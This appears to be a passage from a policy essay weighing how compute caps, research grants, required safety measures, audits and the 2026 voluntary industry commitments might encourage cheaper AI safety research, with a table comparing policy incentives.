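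How much a limit on capability research encourages safety research depends on what counts as safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log how they use their compute, classify each job, and publish the totals after an outside auditor has checked them. Companies would then move compute from capability research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also makes AI safer. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on compute for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

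Under this definition, many alignment windfalls would count towards the cap. Work on human feedback would compete with other capability research for scarce compute, while safety research with no commercial use would be exempt. The cap would therefore favour the kind of research that companies neglect, but it could discourage useful safety work that also improves performance.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept a similar drawback. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI, because companies will change or redescribe their activities to avoid limits on capability research. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a narrower policy that would apply only once automated AI research passed a danger threshold. The government would then reward companies for moving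 resources out of risky research and into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

Requiring a particular safety measure has a different effect from paying for research. If a law required companies to monitor their AI agents, they would look for cheaper ways to do it, as OpenAI has reason to do now. They would have little reason to exceed the requirement, a weakness the early scrubber rules shared. They would also have little reason to invent a replacement for monitoring, even if future models stopped writing down their reasoning and monitoring became less useful.

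A research grant can pay for that replacement years before anyone needs it. It can also pay for tests and theory that no single company would fund, because competitors would benefit too. But a grant does not make anyone use the results. If a safety method still reduces performance by 10 per cent when the grant ends, developers may not use it unless the law requires it or customers demand it.

| Policy | What a company gains by making safety cheaper | Research it is likely to encourage |
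|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Nothing, unless it has another reason to use the result | Tests, theory and methods that any company can use |
| Minimum safety spending | No saving, though the same money buys more safety | Whatever the rule counts as safety |
| A required measure | Lower costs of compliance | Cheaper versions of that measure |
| A required level of safety | Lower costs of compliance, by any method | Any method that improves the measured result |
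| Liability | A cheaper way to avoid damages | Ways to prevent harms that courts can trace |

Requiring a level of safety would let companies choose the cheapest way to reach it, as a carbon price lets them choose the cheapest way to cut emissions. Such a rule would depend most heavily on measurement, because a company can pass a poor test without making its systems safer. Early research on evaluation therefore makes this kind of rule possible, and it also helps automated researchers.

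### Audits and the 2026 commitments

Audits can give companies credit for safety that customers cannot observe. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Anthropic has also said it will give outside evaluators access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. An audit rewards cheaper safety only if something depends on the result, such as a contract, an insurance premium or permission to release a model. Otherwise, a poor result may only hurt the company's reputation somewhat.

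The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Companies can meet these standards by hiring people if they only require a team and an auditor, but if they set a level of safety that auditors can measure, companies will save money by finding cheaper ways to reach it.

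Companies might start looking for cheaper safety methods before the standards apply, as firms did in Goulder's simulation of a carbon tax announced in advance. But a voluntary commitment is much less certain than that tax, and OpenAI's 20 per cent promise gives reason to doubt that companies will keep such commitments when computing power is scarce.

It is too early to see any effect of these commitments on safety research, because the first deadline has not passed. The clearest fall in a safety cost so far, that of Anthropic's classifiers, came before the commitments. Any effect will also be hard to detect. Popp could compare energy prices with 25 years of patents, but the only comparable figure for safety's share of AI research compute covers one company for one week. Regular audited disclosures of the kind Larsen and Dean propose would show whether that share rises after a new rule. Researchers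 would also need figures for the cost of each safeguard, since a company that made safety much cheaper might use less compute for safety.
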